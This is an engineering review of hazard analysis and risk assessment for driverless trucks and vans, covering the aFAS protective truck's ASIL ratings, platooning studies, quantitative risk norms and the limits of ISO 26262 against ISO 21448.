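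The team then separated steering beyond the specified limit, which Nolte and colleagues give as 3 degrees to the left, from steering errors within it. A new goal, SG03, covers steering beyond the limit. Motorway curves are wide enough for the truck to follow them within 3 degrees. SG03 kept the ASIL D rating, but a limiter only has to check one angle and does not have to locate the road. Assuming the limiter works, the worst remaining error is a slow drift into the right-hand lane at around 0.4 metres per second. Other drivers can react to that, so the team lowered SG12 to ASIL B.

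The limiter works like those in driver assistance, except that other motorists have to react to the remaining drift instead of the driver.

### Selected ratings

| What goes wrong | S | E | C | ASIL | Safety goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering goes beyond the specified limit | S3 | E4 | C3 | D | SG03 |
| Truck drifts over the marking, with a convoy of trucks in the right-hand lane | S2 | E4 | C2 | B | SG12 |
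| Truck drifts over the marking, with cars in the right-hand lane | S3 | E4 | C1 | B | SG12 |
| Display shows the wrong operating mode | S2 | E4 | C1 | A | SG07 |
| Truck ignores an obstacle, with a person standing in front of it | S2 | E2 | C1 | QM | SG13 |
| Truck ignores a stopped vehicle with people sitting inside | S0 | E2 | C3 | QM | SG13 |
| Truck stops without reason in an acceleration or deceleration lane | S2 | E4 | C0 | QM | SG04 |

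Both rows for SG12 add up to 8, which gives ASIL B, but their severity and controllability classes differ. In the convoy, the first truck hides the protective truck from the driver behind until it swerves round it. The second driver has less time to react, so controllability is C2, but the team expected the vehicles only to touch, so severity is S2. A car driver can see the protective truck from far off and avoid it easily (C1), but hitting it at motorway speed could be fatal (S3). If the experts had rated controllability one class worse for either group of drivers, SG12 would have been ASIL C.

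Obstacle detection was rated QM, which is surprising for a driverless vehicle. The team chose E2 because obstacles appear on the hard shoulder about once a week, and a stopped car between the protective truck and the work vehicle is rarer still. A person standing there could step aside from a truck moving at 12 km/h. People sitting in a stopped car could do almost nothing to avoid a collision, but the team expected the cabin to protect them from any injury at that speed, which gives S0 and therefore QM. Under the standard's frequency classes, a weekly situation would be E3, but the severity, exposure and controllability classes for the person on foot would then add up to 6, which is still QM.

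The mode display matters because a wrong reading can mislead the crew of the work vehicle. Suppose they stop before an acceleration lane and the protective truck is waiting in Follow Mode, but the display wrongly shows Safe Halt or Coupled Mode. When the crew drives on, the truck follows later than they expect and enters a stretch of road that Follow Mode cannot handle, where it may drift into the right-hand lane. The team rated this hazard ASIL A. According to Stolte and colleagues, the experts who discussed the project before it started had underestimated how much work the display and the AFA Logic would need.

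The display's ASIL A rating looks too low by the table's own standards. The row for a truck convoy describes the same drift as the corresponding SG12 row and explains drivers' reactions the same way, but its controllability rating is C1 instead of C2. The row for cars gives the same reason for severity as its SG12 counterpart, a collision at a high difference in speed, but the rating is S2 instead of S3. Using the SG12 ratings in either row would make the display ASIL B.

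### From safety goals to a truck in traffic

The next step was the functional safety concept, which Nolte and colleagues illustrate with SG12. "Keep a safe distance from the marking" became a requirement to stay at least 0.28 metres away from it, which limited how far the steering controller could overshoot its intended path. Monitors had to check that the truck met such requirements as it drove. *Functional Safety Concept Generation Within the Process of Preliminary Design* (Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues, 2019) contains the full set of functional safety requirements and part of the safety argument.

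aFAS kept the ISO 26262 procedure but applied it to more than the standard requires. Graubohm and Maurer explain that the hazard analysis covered faults, confusion about the operating mode, and cases in which working sensors fail to recognise the lane marking or the work vehicle. These recognition failures now fall under ISO 21448.

The partners tested the truck on a closed track, then on a newly built motorway with no traffic, and finally in live traffic on the section chosen for the demonstration. They injected faults to see whether the safety mechanisms responded. A driver who could intervene sat in the truck throughout the tests. At the public demonstration in 2018, no one was in the truck. The driver had moved to the vehicle in front and could only stop the truck by radio.

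The demonstration is good evidence that a team can take a driverless truck through the concept phase of ISO 26262 and build the resulting design, but it cannot show how often the truck would fail in years of service. Narrowing the driving task also depended on the crew, because some ratings assume that workers follow instructions. Driving along the shoulder with no work vehicle ahead was rated E0, the class for practically impossible situations, because the operating instructions prohibit it. This assumption makes little difference to the result. Even if crews broke the rule a few times a year (E2), the severity, exposure and controllability classes would add up to 6, and the rating would still be QM.

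### Driverless delivery vans in a depot

Pandey and colleagues applied the aFAS procedure to a different kind of restricted area, a depot where delivery vans move without drivers between parking, washing, charging and loading. Sensors around the depot cover the whole floor, and a central computer sends each van its path ten times a second. The vans keep their ordinary brakes, steering and throttle and carry a radar and camera for emergency braking.

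All eight hazardous events end with a van hitting a pedestrian. The causes include failed brakes, a lost radio link and an emergency stop button that does not work. The analysts derived six safety goals from these events and rated each goal in three settings. Low speed means under 10 mph (16 km/h), and high speed 10 to 25 mph (16 to 40 km/h). "Controlled" means the depot restricts where people may walk.

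| Safety goal | Low speed, controlled | High speed, controlled | High speed, uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van detects obstacles and avoids them | QM | QM | B |
| Van can brake to a full stop | QM | QM | B |
| Speed and acceleration stay within limits | A | A | C |
| Radio link is robust and monitored | QM | QM | A |
| Depot sensors detect obstacles | QM | A | C |
| Emergency stop is always available | QM | A | C |

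Pandey and colleagues recommend starting with controlled low-speed operation. Their table suggests that keeping people away matters more than keeping speed down. With access controlled, higher speed raises the ratings of only two of the six safety goals, each from QM to ASIL A. Letting people walk freely where trucks run at high speed raises all six, five of them by two levels. The table has no column for low speed with unrestricted access, so it doesn't show what a speed limit achieves without access control.

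The speed limit is the one safety goal that never falls to QM. The other goals have low ratings because this simple restriction is assumed to hold, so it needs its own ASIL, as the steering limiter does in aFAS.

Some of the reasoning is weak. The analysts justify the B for obstacle detection by saying that automatic emergency braking gives some controllability. But in their design, emergency braking relies on a signal from the obstacle detection system, so it cannot help when that system has failed. They also let a van drive for up to 3 seconds without a radio link, reasoning that at 15 mph it would cover 10 metres in that time, which is the range of its sensors. It would cover 20 metres, so their argument supports a limit of 1.5 seconds. The paper gives no S, E and C ratings for the individual events, so readers cannot check the ASILs as they can with aFAS.

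### What the aFAS team thought of its own method

Stolte and colleagues are cautious about how far the approach extends. Although their truck had a very small task, the team struggled to keep the item definition and the HARA consistent. The item definition was written in ordinary language, with a few tables and figures. The team extracted the functions by hand over several rounds because the text omitted some and contradicted itself about others. They identified the safety goal of keeping the anti-lock brakes working late, although it was closely related to a goal already on the list.

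The ratings rested mostly on the judgement of people whose experience ranged from one year to more than ten. The consortium had investigated a few exposure figures, such as how often vehicles make emergency stops on the hard shoulder, but had no such data for severity or controllability. SAE's guidance on choosing ASIL ratings helped little because it did not cover driving on the hard shoulder.

A single doubtful judgement can decide whether a function needs an ASIL. The team rated an unwanted stop in an acceleration or deceleration lane as C0, controllable in general, because drivers leaving the motorway are already braking and those joining it are usually not yet going fast. But a driver who is accelerating and looking over one shoulder for a gap might find a stationary truck harder to avoid. A controllability rating of C1 would have resulted in ASIL A.

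Stolte and colleagues warn that a team relying on expert knowledge alone could miss scenarios and build an unsafe system. They conclude that conventional HARA methods are only partly suitable for driverless vehicles, especially those with wider tasks, and that such vehicles will need more systematic methods and tools. Others in the project had begun generating scenarios by computer, but experts still had to assess every one by hand.

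### The same reasoning at 80 km/h

The published table already contains some ratings for road speed with a driver at the wheel, because a worker drives the truck to the site at up to 90 km/h and the added electronics could interfere on the way. Unwanted steering and unwanted braking that locks the wheels are both rated ASIL D. Unwanted full braking with working anti-lock brakes is rated ASIL C.

An accidental switch to Safe Halt in the same traffic is only ASIL B, because Safe Halt brakes less hard. The team assumed a following vehicle 35 metres behind, whose driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. At 90 km/h that vehicle needs about 90 metres to stop. The truck in Safe Halt stops in 78 metres, so with the gap the following vehicle has 113 metres. If the truck braked at 7 metres per second squared instead, the following vehicle would have only 80 metres.

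The steering limiter works poorly at higher speeds. A truck with a wheelbase of 4.5 metres and its front wheels turned by 3 degrees follows a circle with a radius of about 86 metres. At 80 km/h, its sideways acceleration would be nearly 6 metres per second squared, enough to roll a typical loaded tractor-trailer. A motorway truck would need a much lower limit, but it must still get round bends. A limit of half a degree would allow bends with a radius of about 500 metres or more. The table compares the two limits for a truck that starts out straight and suddenly steers as far as the limiter allows, using simple geometry that ignores tyre slip.

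| | Hard shoulder | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 12 km/h | 80 km/h |
| Steering limit | 3° | 0.5° |
| Time to move 60 cm sideways | 3.0 s | 1.1 s |
| Sideways speed at that point | 0.4 m/s | 1.1 m/s |
| Distance to stop at 4 m/s² | 1.4 m | 62 m |

At 80 km/h, even the tighter limit lets the truck leave its lane in about a second, moving sideways almost three times as fast as the drift that other motorists could handle in aFAS. Engineers could vary the limit with the curvature of the road, bringing it close to zero on straight sections. But the limiter would then need a map or a camera to locate the curves, and it would no longer be the simple device that made ASIL D practical.

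The rating for obstacle detection, which was QM in aFAS, changes even more. A truck travelling at 80 km/h that fails to brake for stationary traffic can kill people who cannot get out of the way, so severity becomes S3 and controllability C3. Long-distance trucks meet slow or stopped traffic on many of their trips, so exposure is E3, which gives ASIL C, or E4, which gives ASIL D. Stopping is also no longer harmless, because a truck that halts in a traffic lane becomes an obstacle itself.

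Narrowing the driving task still helps on a motorway. A truck that drives only between two depots, in dry weather, on a route without roadworks, needs a shorter item definition than one that can go anywhere. But it still shares the road with other people at high speed, so it lacks the slow speed and empty shoulder that gave aFAS its lower ratings.

### Truck platoons

Platooning is the most natural way to apply the aFAS idea to motorway driving. A person drives the first truck and decides the route, the speed and when to change lanes. The trucks behind only have to follow, much as the protective truck does in Coupled Mode.

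Polinori and colleagues published a HARA for a heavy-truck platoon in 2021 and found no earlier public hazard analysis of one. They covered Levels 1 and 2, with an attentive driver in every truck, and warned that the results may not fully apply at higher levels.

Pezzano, Dhurjati and colleagues (2022) analysed two functions in *Final Version Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment and Functional Safety Concept*, a report from the European project ENSEMBLE with contributors from Daimler, Iveco and Scania. In the first, drivers in all the trucks remain responsible and keep gaps of around 1.5 seconds, or 33 metres at 80 km/h. In the second, the following trucks drive themselves at gaps down to 0.3 seconds, or less than 7 metres. The analysts identified 5 hazards for the first function and 22 for the second, partly because the second has a wider task that includes steering.

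ENSEMBLE revised its definitions of the platooning levels after the first safety results, as supporters of narrowing would recommend. It then built only the version with drivers. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, records seven demonstrator trucks from all the EU truck manufacturers. The driverless version stayed theoretical, partly because some of the technology was not mature enough. The HARA for that version shows that engineers can carry out the analysis for driverless trucks at motorway speed, but the project never had to meet the resulting safety goals with real hardware.

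A smaller Dutch study took driverless following as far as a prototype, though with Renault Twizys, which are tiny electric cars. Kochanthara, Rood and colleagues (2021), in *A Functional Safety Assessment Method for Cooperative Automotive Architecture*, found 57 hazards and 340 hazardous events for a motorway platoon. They merged these into 25 safety goals, only eight more than aFAS had. This supports the case for narrowing the driving task, since the number of goals can stay manageable even when the number of events does not. The paper describes most of the goals as ASIL D, but by its own count 7 of the 25 are. Of the 31 functional safety requirements, 17 are ASIL D, because most requirements serve several goals and take the highest rating among them.

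In the study, a safety goal for the follower also creates a requirement for the leader, because the follower may crash if the leader's acceleration sensor sends a wrong value. Of the 57 hazards, 26 came from analysing the platoon as a single item. An operator that simplifies the driverless truck by having it follow another vehicle therefore has to include that vehicle in the safety work, even if another company built it.

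None of these analyses covers a driverless truck travelling alone on a motorway, so outsiders can check the narrowing argument in detail only at low speed. This gap in the literature is not evidence that the method fails on motorways, because developers of such trucks may well have done an analysis and kept it confidential.

Commercial pressure also favors widening the task. ENSEMBLE's *Multibrand Truck Platooning* (2022) reports that only the driverless version offers fleet owners a direct business case, mainly through lower driver costs. The benefits of the version with drivers, such as safer traffic and more road capacity, go mostly to society.

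## The case for replacing the hazard table with limits on accident frequency

A driverless truck at 80 km/h meets far more kinds of situation than one that follows a road crew along a hard shoulder. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, think the aFAS team's repeated hazard analysis may work for such a simple task but will not scale to more advanced driving. Some of them had tried a similar method in 2016. The method did not solve the problem of missed situations, and they found it hard to define hazards for an ADS's tactical decisions, such as how fast to drive and how much distance to keep.

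They therefore propose replacing the table of hazardous events with a quantitative risk norm, which sets a maximum frequency for harm of each severity. Engineers would derive safety goals by limiting how often each kind of accident may occur, so that the totals stay within the norm. The seven researchers worked at the Swedish research institute RISE, the driving-software developers Zenuity and Autonomous Intelligent Driving, and Volvo Technology, part of the truck maker Volvo Group.

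### Why a HARA fits an ADS badly

Engineers can bound the relevant situations for a lane-keeping assistant because it does one thing. The task of an ADS is closer to "drive safely from A to B", and Warg and colleagues call the number of relevant situations virtually infinite unless the ODD is very small. Systematic methods for listing hazards help, but a team still has to argue that its list is complete, because a missing situation can mean a missing safety goal.

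Exposure is also harder to rate for an ADS than for a truck with a driver. With a driver, analysts can take exposure from statistics on how people use trucks, because the function under analysis does not change that use. An ADS sets its own speed and following distance, which affect how often it encounters hazardous situations. A truck that stays three seconds behind the vehicle ahead will need to brake hard less often than one that stays one second behind. An exposure rating for hard braking therefore assumes a driving style that engineers may not have designed yet, and Warg and colleagues warn that this can lead to circular reasoning.

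They also argue that, for an ADS, engineers cannot define a hazard separately from the situation in which it does harm. Their example is a fault that limits braking to 4 metres per second squared on dry asphalt. A driver who approaches a pedestrian at high speed expects stronger braking, so analysts can call the fault a hazard and ask how often drivers need to brake harder than the fault allows. An ADS that has detected the fault can slow down. A truck that brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops from 80 km/h in about 35 metres. With the fault it needs 62 metres, but from 60 km/h it needs only about 35. If the ADS also has a general instruction to avoid braking harder than 3 metres per second squared for comfort, it will rarely need more than 4.

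This example holds only if the ADS has had time to adapt. If the fault appears just as the truck starts braking for a queue 50 metres ahead, the truck hits the last vehicle at about 35 km/h. Engineers still have to work out how often that could happen and how quickly the ADS must detect the fault.

Finally, conditions vary by season and place. A truck in northern Sweden meets snow constantly in January and never in July, but a HARA gives snow one exposure rating for the whole ODD. Warg and colleagues expect designs based on such ratings to be too cautious much of the time. They would let the ADS use current data on the weather or nearby pedestrians.

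### How the norm produces safety goals

Engineers first divide consequences into classes by severity. Warg and colleagues give an example with three classes of injury, the worst being death, and three classes of unwanted events that injure nobody, such as frightening a pedestrian, forcing another driver into an emergency manoeuvre or denting a car. Each class gets a budget, the highest frequency at which consequences in that class may occur. More severe classes get smaller budgets.

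The next step is to sort everything that could go wrong into incident types that do not overlap and that together cover every possible incident. A type usually combines what the vehicle meets with how close it comes or how hard it hits. For pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, the paper gives three examples:

| Incident type | Possible consequences |
|---|---|
| Vehicle comes within 1 m at more than 10 km/h but does not hit the person | Unwanted events without injury |
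| Collision at less than 10 km/h | Light or moderate injury |
| Collision at 10 to 70 km/h | Injury or death |

A full classification would need further types, for instance for faster collisions and for accidents that the truck causes between other road users.

Engineers then use accident data to estimate what share of each incident type leads to each class of consequence. If incident type 1 occurs *f*₁ times per hour and a share *p*₁ of those incidents causes moderate injuries, the type contributes *f*₁*p*₁ moderate injuries per hour. For *n* incident types and a budget *F*, the condition is:

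*f*₁*p*₁ + *f*₂*p*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*p*ₙ < *F*

The same condition has to hold for every other consequence class, each with its own shares and budget.

Each incident type produces one safety goal. One goal might limit pedestrian collisions at speeds under 10 km/h to fewer than a stated number per hour. The goal has a frequency instead of an ASIL and does not specify a component, a driving situation or a fault-tolerant time interval. Engineers work these out later, in the functional safety concept, where they can also choose among better sensors, stronger brakes and slower driving.

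Engineers can easily make the list of incident types complete. *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren, 2025) notes that they can add a general type for all "other" incidents. But they then have to show that these incidents are rare enough, which is difficult without knowing what could cause them. Warg and colleagues accept that engineers will still need to analyse scenarios and failures. Under their method, an overlooked scenario no longer leaves a gap in the safety goals, but it can still leave a gap in the evidence that the truck meets them.

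### A worked example

Suppose the budget for moderate injuries is 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or three in ten million hours, and only two incident types can cause them. Incident A is a slow collision with another vehicle, and incident B is a faster one.

| | Incident A | Incident B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents per hour | 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | |
| Share with moderate injury | 30% | 60% | |
| Moderate injuries per hour | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
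| Moderate injuries per hour after cutting A to 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

The first design exceeds the budget, but cutting incident A by 30% brings the total below it. Preventing every B collision would not be enough, because A alone uses up the whole budget and the total has to stay below it.

Adding a second consequence class can change where the engineers should put their effort. Suppose a fifth of B collisions cause severe injuries, and the budget for severe injuries is 1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Incident B then causes 2 × 10⁻⁸ severe injuries per hour, twice the budget. If the engineers reduce B to 0.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, it meets the severe-injury budget and also causes fewer moderate injuries. Incident A can then occur up to 9 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, so the engineers don't need to reduce slow collisions as much as before.

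### Adding up the contributions of many components

Warg and colleagues would also like to use frequencies further down the design, partly because of how components inherit ASILs. In theory, engineers could derive requirements for thousands of software elements from one ASIL A safety goal. The goal would still count as ASIL A even though thousands of different faults could violate it. The standard tacitly assumes that the design behind each goal is fairly simple, which is true of most conventional functions but may not be true of an ADS. If each of 2,000 elements violated the goal once in 100 million hours, together they would violate it once in 50,000 hours. A fleet of a hundred trucks that each drive 3,000 hours a year would average six violations a year.

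This criticism mainly concerns design errors, since the hardware targets already limit the combined rate of random failures at the higher ASILs. But software has no accepted failure rate to add to the total, and Warg and colleagues would keep the ISO 26262 development methods as evidence against design errors. Some of the numbers in their total would therefore still be based on judgement.

Limits on accident frequency would also permit combinations of components that ASIL decomposition does not allow. Suppose a truck has three different sensing systems, each of which misses one pedestrian in a thousand. ASIL decomposition never lets engineers meet an ASIL D requirement with QM elements alone, but if the misses are independent, all three systems miss only one pedestrian in a billion. This result again depends on independence. If heavy spray blinds all three systems for one pedestrian in 100,000,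 the combined miss rate is 10,000 times higher than calculated.

A single limit on accident frequency can cover every cause, whether a broken wire, a programming error or a working camera that fails to recognise someone. It would therefore include the harm that ISO 21448 addresses, which occurs without a fault.

### One norm for many kinds of truck

A risk norm stays the same when the trailer or body changes, unlike the ratings in a HARA, so a manufacturer can use the same budgets for its whole range and vary only how it divides them between incident types. Suppose a heavier version of the truck in the worked example causes moderate injuries in 40% of A collisions instead of 30%. To stay within the same limit on injuries per hour, with B at its original frequency, the manufacturer must keep A below 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour instead of 8 × 10⁻⁷.

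Versions of a truck can share a budget more easily than they can share evidence. The heavier truck takes longer to stop and may roll over more easily, so the manufacturer has to show separately that it meets its tighter limit. The budget's unit also matters, because if a yard truck that drives at 10 km/h and a motorway truck that drives at 80 km/h have the same budget per hour, the yard truck could injure eight times as many people per kilometre.

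The norm came out of a Swedish research project that ran from 2017 to 2020 and included trucks. *ESPLANADE*, the project's public report (Warg, 2020), describes a truck that a driver takes from a terminal to a motorway before handing over to the ADS. If the driver does not take over again when the truck is about to leave its ODD, the truck stops in its lane. The aFAS analysis treated standstill as the safe state, but under a risk norm a car running into the stationary truck would count against the budget, so engineers would have to limit how often the truck stops in its lane. Warg and colleagues invented all the examples in their paper for illustration, so none of its figures is a proposed limit for a real truck.

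### Who sets the budget

Warg and colleagues do not give numbers for the limits. They expect society and customers to set an upper limit on acceptable risk, and they want the norm to agree with the state of the art in industry and research.

The European Union, in its 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, suggests an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. It derived this figure from accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Ten thousand trucks that each drive 3,000 hours a year could kill three people annually and stay within the limit. The hardware targets for five ASIL D safety goals add up to 5 × 10⁻⁸ violations per hour. If every violation killed one person, hardware failures alone could cause half the deaths the EU limit allows.

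Manufacturers may use other measures if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. Guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) leaves the choice of services to the manufacturer. It adds that the public may accept fewer crashes from automated vehicles than from conventional ones, and that tightening the criteria over time may be good practice.

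Any comparison with human drivers depends on which drivers the manufacturer chooses. Koopman (2024), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that deaths per vehicle mile vary by a factor of 3.4 between US states. A 60-year-old driver is about 3.5 times as safe as a 16-year-old, and 28% of deaths involve driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs. A benchmark based on the average driver would therefore include drunk drivers.

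### How the risk falls on different people

A limit on total deaths does not restrict who dies. Warg and colleagues give the example of an ADS that causes few deaths overall, but whose designers assign all of them to collisions with children because children are harder to avoid than adults, which they think would hardly be acceptable. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) raises the wider problem of risk transfer, in which total harm falls but some people face more danger. For example, a truck fleet might kill fewer car occupants but more cyclists.

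Engineers can set a separate limit for each group by defining an incident type for it. However, Warg and colleagues also say that distinguishing between types is useful only if engineers can turn the distinction into requirements on the system. If the sensors cannot reliably tell a child from a short adult, sensor designers can do little with a separate limit for children. Engineers could instead make the limit for all pedestrians strict enough to protect children.

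A fleet could also have an acceptable accident rate overall and still be dangerous at one badly marked exit. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk for assisted* (2025) distinguishes macroscopic risk, the average risk to society, from microscopic risk, the risk in a single scene or scenario. Gyllenhammar and colleagues answer that engineers can add limits for specific situations to the fleet-wide limits, and that they also need qualitative safety requirements.

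Warg and colleagues expect their explicit limits to be controversial, since a limit above zero in effect permits a company to kill and injure a certain number of people. They reply that current standards do the same less openly, which can hide weaknesses such as the problem with ASIL inheritance. *Risk Management Core* (2023) supports them, finding that ISO 26262 does not state what level of risk its authors considered acceptable when they defined the ASILs, or how much each ASIL has to reduce risk. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) offers speed limits as a comparison, since they already weigh risk against the flow of traffic without putting a number on the risk.

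### Proving that accidents are rare enough

Showing that a truck meets a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is much harder than setting the limit. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated* (2021) gives the minimum length of a test with no fatal accidents as −ln(*α*)/*p*, where *p* is the maximum acceptable rate and *α* is the chance of seeing no accident if the true rate is exactly *p*. At 95% confidence, *α* is 0.05 and −ln(*α*) is about 3, so the test needs about 30 million hours, which would take a century with a hundred trucks each driving 3,000 hours a year.

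A single fatal accident during the test raises the required test time to about 47 million hours. Even a truck whose true rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of completing 30 million hours without a fatal accident. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%.

Stricter limits take longer to verify by testing. *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020) cites a calculation by Koopman and a colleague for a million vehicles that each operate one hour a day. Limiting the whole fleet to one catastrophic failure every 1,000 days requires an average of a billion operating hours between failures, and a statistically meaningful test would take several billion hours. Dividing an overall limit between incident types also lengthens testing, because the limit for each type is smaller than the total.

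Software updates can also weaken the evidence from past driving. RISE's *SALIENCE4CAV*, a later project on automated vehicles that receive regular updates, notes that the safety argument has to be complete and consistent for every update. If a new version changes how the truck follows other vehicles, millions of hours with the old version are only indirect evidence of how often the new one will have rear-end collisions.

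The ASIL D hardware target is even stricter, but engineers can estimate hardware failure rates from data on individual components. They have no comparable data on how often an ADS will misjudge a cyclist. The need for 30 million hours of driving is therefore a serious objection to making the norm a test that a truck must pass before it enters service. It is a weaker objection to using the norm as a design target, because engineers can reject a design that clearly exceeds its allowed accident frequency without waiting for that much driving.

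### Ways to reduce the amount of testing

The JRC describes three kinds of evidence a manufacturer can combine. The manufacturer can simulate many variations of each scenario and weight the results by how often the scenario occurs. It can replay recordings of entire test drives with the current software. It can also identify several independent weaknesses that must all occur at once to cause harm, and separately test how often each occurs.

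Simulation can also become much more efficient. *Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation* (Gyllenhammar, Åsljung and colleagues, 2025) studied other vehicles cutting in front of a car with adaptive cruise control, emergency braking and a limited sensing range. Its method produced injury probabilities comparable to those from ordinary random sampling, with less than a thousandth of the samples. Both methods still give wrong results if the simulated drivers do not behave like real ones.

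Engineers can also divide the problem into parts that are easier to measure. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) does this for collisions with pedestrians. Suppose the norm allows one such collision in a million hours, and a pedestrian steps in front of the vehicle once every thousand hours. The vehicle may then hit at most one in a thousand of these pedestrians, and engineers can test this in a simulator. If it hits more, they can improve the vehicle or lower its speed.

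This calculation brings back exposure as an input, which Warg and colleagues had objected to in the HARA. Exposure is easier to defend here, because the truck has less influence on whether a pedestrian decides to cross than on whether hard braking is needed. But it still has some influence, since people may be more willing to cross in front of a truck that approaches slowly. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) criticises a similar calculation in ISO 21448 because its factors depend on the ADS. It concludes that engineers have to validate each factor or justify treating it as independent.

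The JRC warns that simply adding up residual risks can lead to wrong conclusions. The norm's addition is arithmetically valid because the incident types do not overlap, but if the estimate for one type is off by a factor of ten, the total may be wrong even when the other estimates are good.

### Later work and use in industry

Most of the later research connects the norm to decisions on the road. Its main idea is precautionary safety, which means choosing speeds and distances in advance so that even rare events, such as an animal running into the road, do not push the accident rate above the norm. *Efficient Strategies for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, a doctoral thesis by Gyllenhammar (2025), proposes that the ADS should estimate its own ability to avoid each type of accident and make only decisions that fit the norm. The method accounts for uncertainty in the probabilities,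 so engineers can assess the norm even with limited data.

*A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, 2026) tests a more general version in simulation. A pedestrian steps into the road while another vehicle follows behind the automated one, so braking hard for the pedestrian can cause a rear-end collision. Using limits for several levels of injury improved safety in these tests. Three of the five researchers work at Zenseact, a driving-software company, and the others at two Swedish universities.

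This work has not yet produced a complete safety case. Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren set out an argument with 20 goals, from the norm itself down to the sensors, and list open research problems for 11 of them. One is how to reliably estimate what the sensors can detect, particularly when they use machine learning. Another is whether the method can handle the full complexity of an ADS. The researchers leave evaluation in an industrial setting to future work, and no truck maker appears to have published a safety case based on the norm.

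The broader idea of numerical limits has spread further. Gyllenhammar and colleagues report that ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 technical specification for the safety of automated driving, suggests quantitative criteria for acceptable risk. The specification covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems in trucks and buses as well as cars, according to BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems design verification and validation*.

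BMW's safety framework combines numerical limits with hazard analysis. Warg and colleagues wanted to avoid listing hazardous scenarios, but Werling and colleagues still list them and give each one a share of the acceptable risk. If the risk without safety measures is too high, they write a requirement for the vehicle and use the numerical ranges in IEC 61508 to set the requirement's integrity level. If the system performs better than expected in one scenario and worse in another, they can move part of the first scenario's share to the second.

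## The case for placing ISO 26262 inside a wider safety case

BMW's engineers kept using ISO 26262 for hardware and software but based their safety claim on a broader argument, and a truck maker could do the same. On this view, ISO 26262 handles faults well, and engineers should keep applying it to a driverless truck's steering, brakes and computers. But an automated driving system can also cause a crash when every part works as designed, so compliance with ISO 26262 can support only part of the safety case.

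In *Developments in ISO 26262*, Ward (2024), who heads functional safety at the British engineering company HORIBA MIRA, divides the causes of unsafe behaviour into three kinds. A vehicle may do something its designers did not intend because of a malfunction, which ISO 26262 covers, or an attack, which the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 covers. It may also do exactly what they intended and still hurt someone, which ISO 21448 covers.

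### A stopped van at night

A loaded 40-tonne truck is driving itself along an unlit motorway at 80 km/h. A van has broken down in its lane with no lights on. The truck's camera and radar are working properly and the software has no bugs. The radar detects the van from far away, but bridges and road signs also return echoes, so the designers let the truck brake for a stationary object only after the camera has confirmed it. In the dark, the camera confirms the van at a distance of 60 metres.

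The truck then needs about a second to trigger braking and build up pressure in its air brakes. It hits the van at 39 km/h, whereas a car with the same camera and radar would have stopped in time.

| | Car | Loaded truck |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before full braking | 0.6 s | 1.0 s |
| Braking | 8 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| Distance to stop from 80 km/h | 44 m | 72 m |
| Result if the van is 60 m away | Stops 16 m short | Hits the van at 39 km/h |

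The engineers' HARA would have included a truck that fails to brake for a stationary vehicle, probably at ASIL C or D. The resulting requirements guard against faults that could cause this, for example with a second processor, checks on the radar signal and strict coding rules. None of them helps a working camera recognise a dark van from farther away. Nothing failed, and the software waited for the camera as designed, so there is no malfunction for the HARA to rate.

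The engineers could require the truck to detect every stopped vehicle at 80 metres, so that missing the van would violate a requirement. Werling and colleagues discuss a similar rule, under which a system has to detect pedestrians within 50 metres and locate them to within a metre. No current perception system does this every time, and engineers will keep finding violations however long they test. Under ISO 26262, developers are supposed to resolve every error they find, and they can accept a small remaining error rate only for random hardware failures.

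The aFAS team put recognition failures into its hazard analysis anyway, but its slow truck could stop almost at once.

### What ISO 21448 adds

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), including foreseeable misuse and limits of the design. Engineers look for *functional insufficiencies*, which are gaps in the specification or limits in performance, and for the *triggering conditions* that expose them. In the example, the insufficiency is the camera's short range in the dark combined with the rule to wait for the camera. The triggering condition is an unlit vehicle on an unlit road.

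The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Following a truck with working tail lights | An unlit van in the lane, once a test has revealed the problem |
| Unknown | An odd scene that the truck happens to handle well | A polished tanker that reflects the empty road, if nobody has thought of it |

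Development should shrink both groups of hazardous scenarios, known and unknown. Engineers deal with known ones by changing the design or the ODD and retesting. They search for unknown ones with varied simulations, long road tests and monitoring after release. Discovering the problem with the unlit van lets engineers address it, but does not by itself make the truck safer.

They could make the truck drive more slowly in the dark. At 72 km/h it covers 20 metres during the one-second delay and 40 metres while braking, which uses all of the 60 metres available. Cutting the speed by a tenth therefore prevents this crash. ISO 26262 then applies again, because the night-time speed limit becomes part of the item definition, and a software bug that lets the truck exceed it is a malfunction that the HARA can rate.

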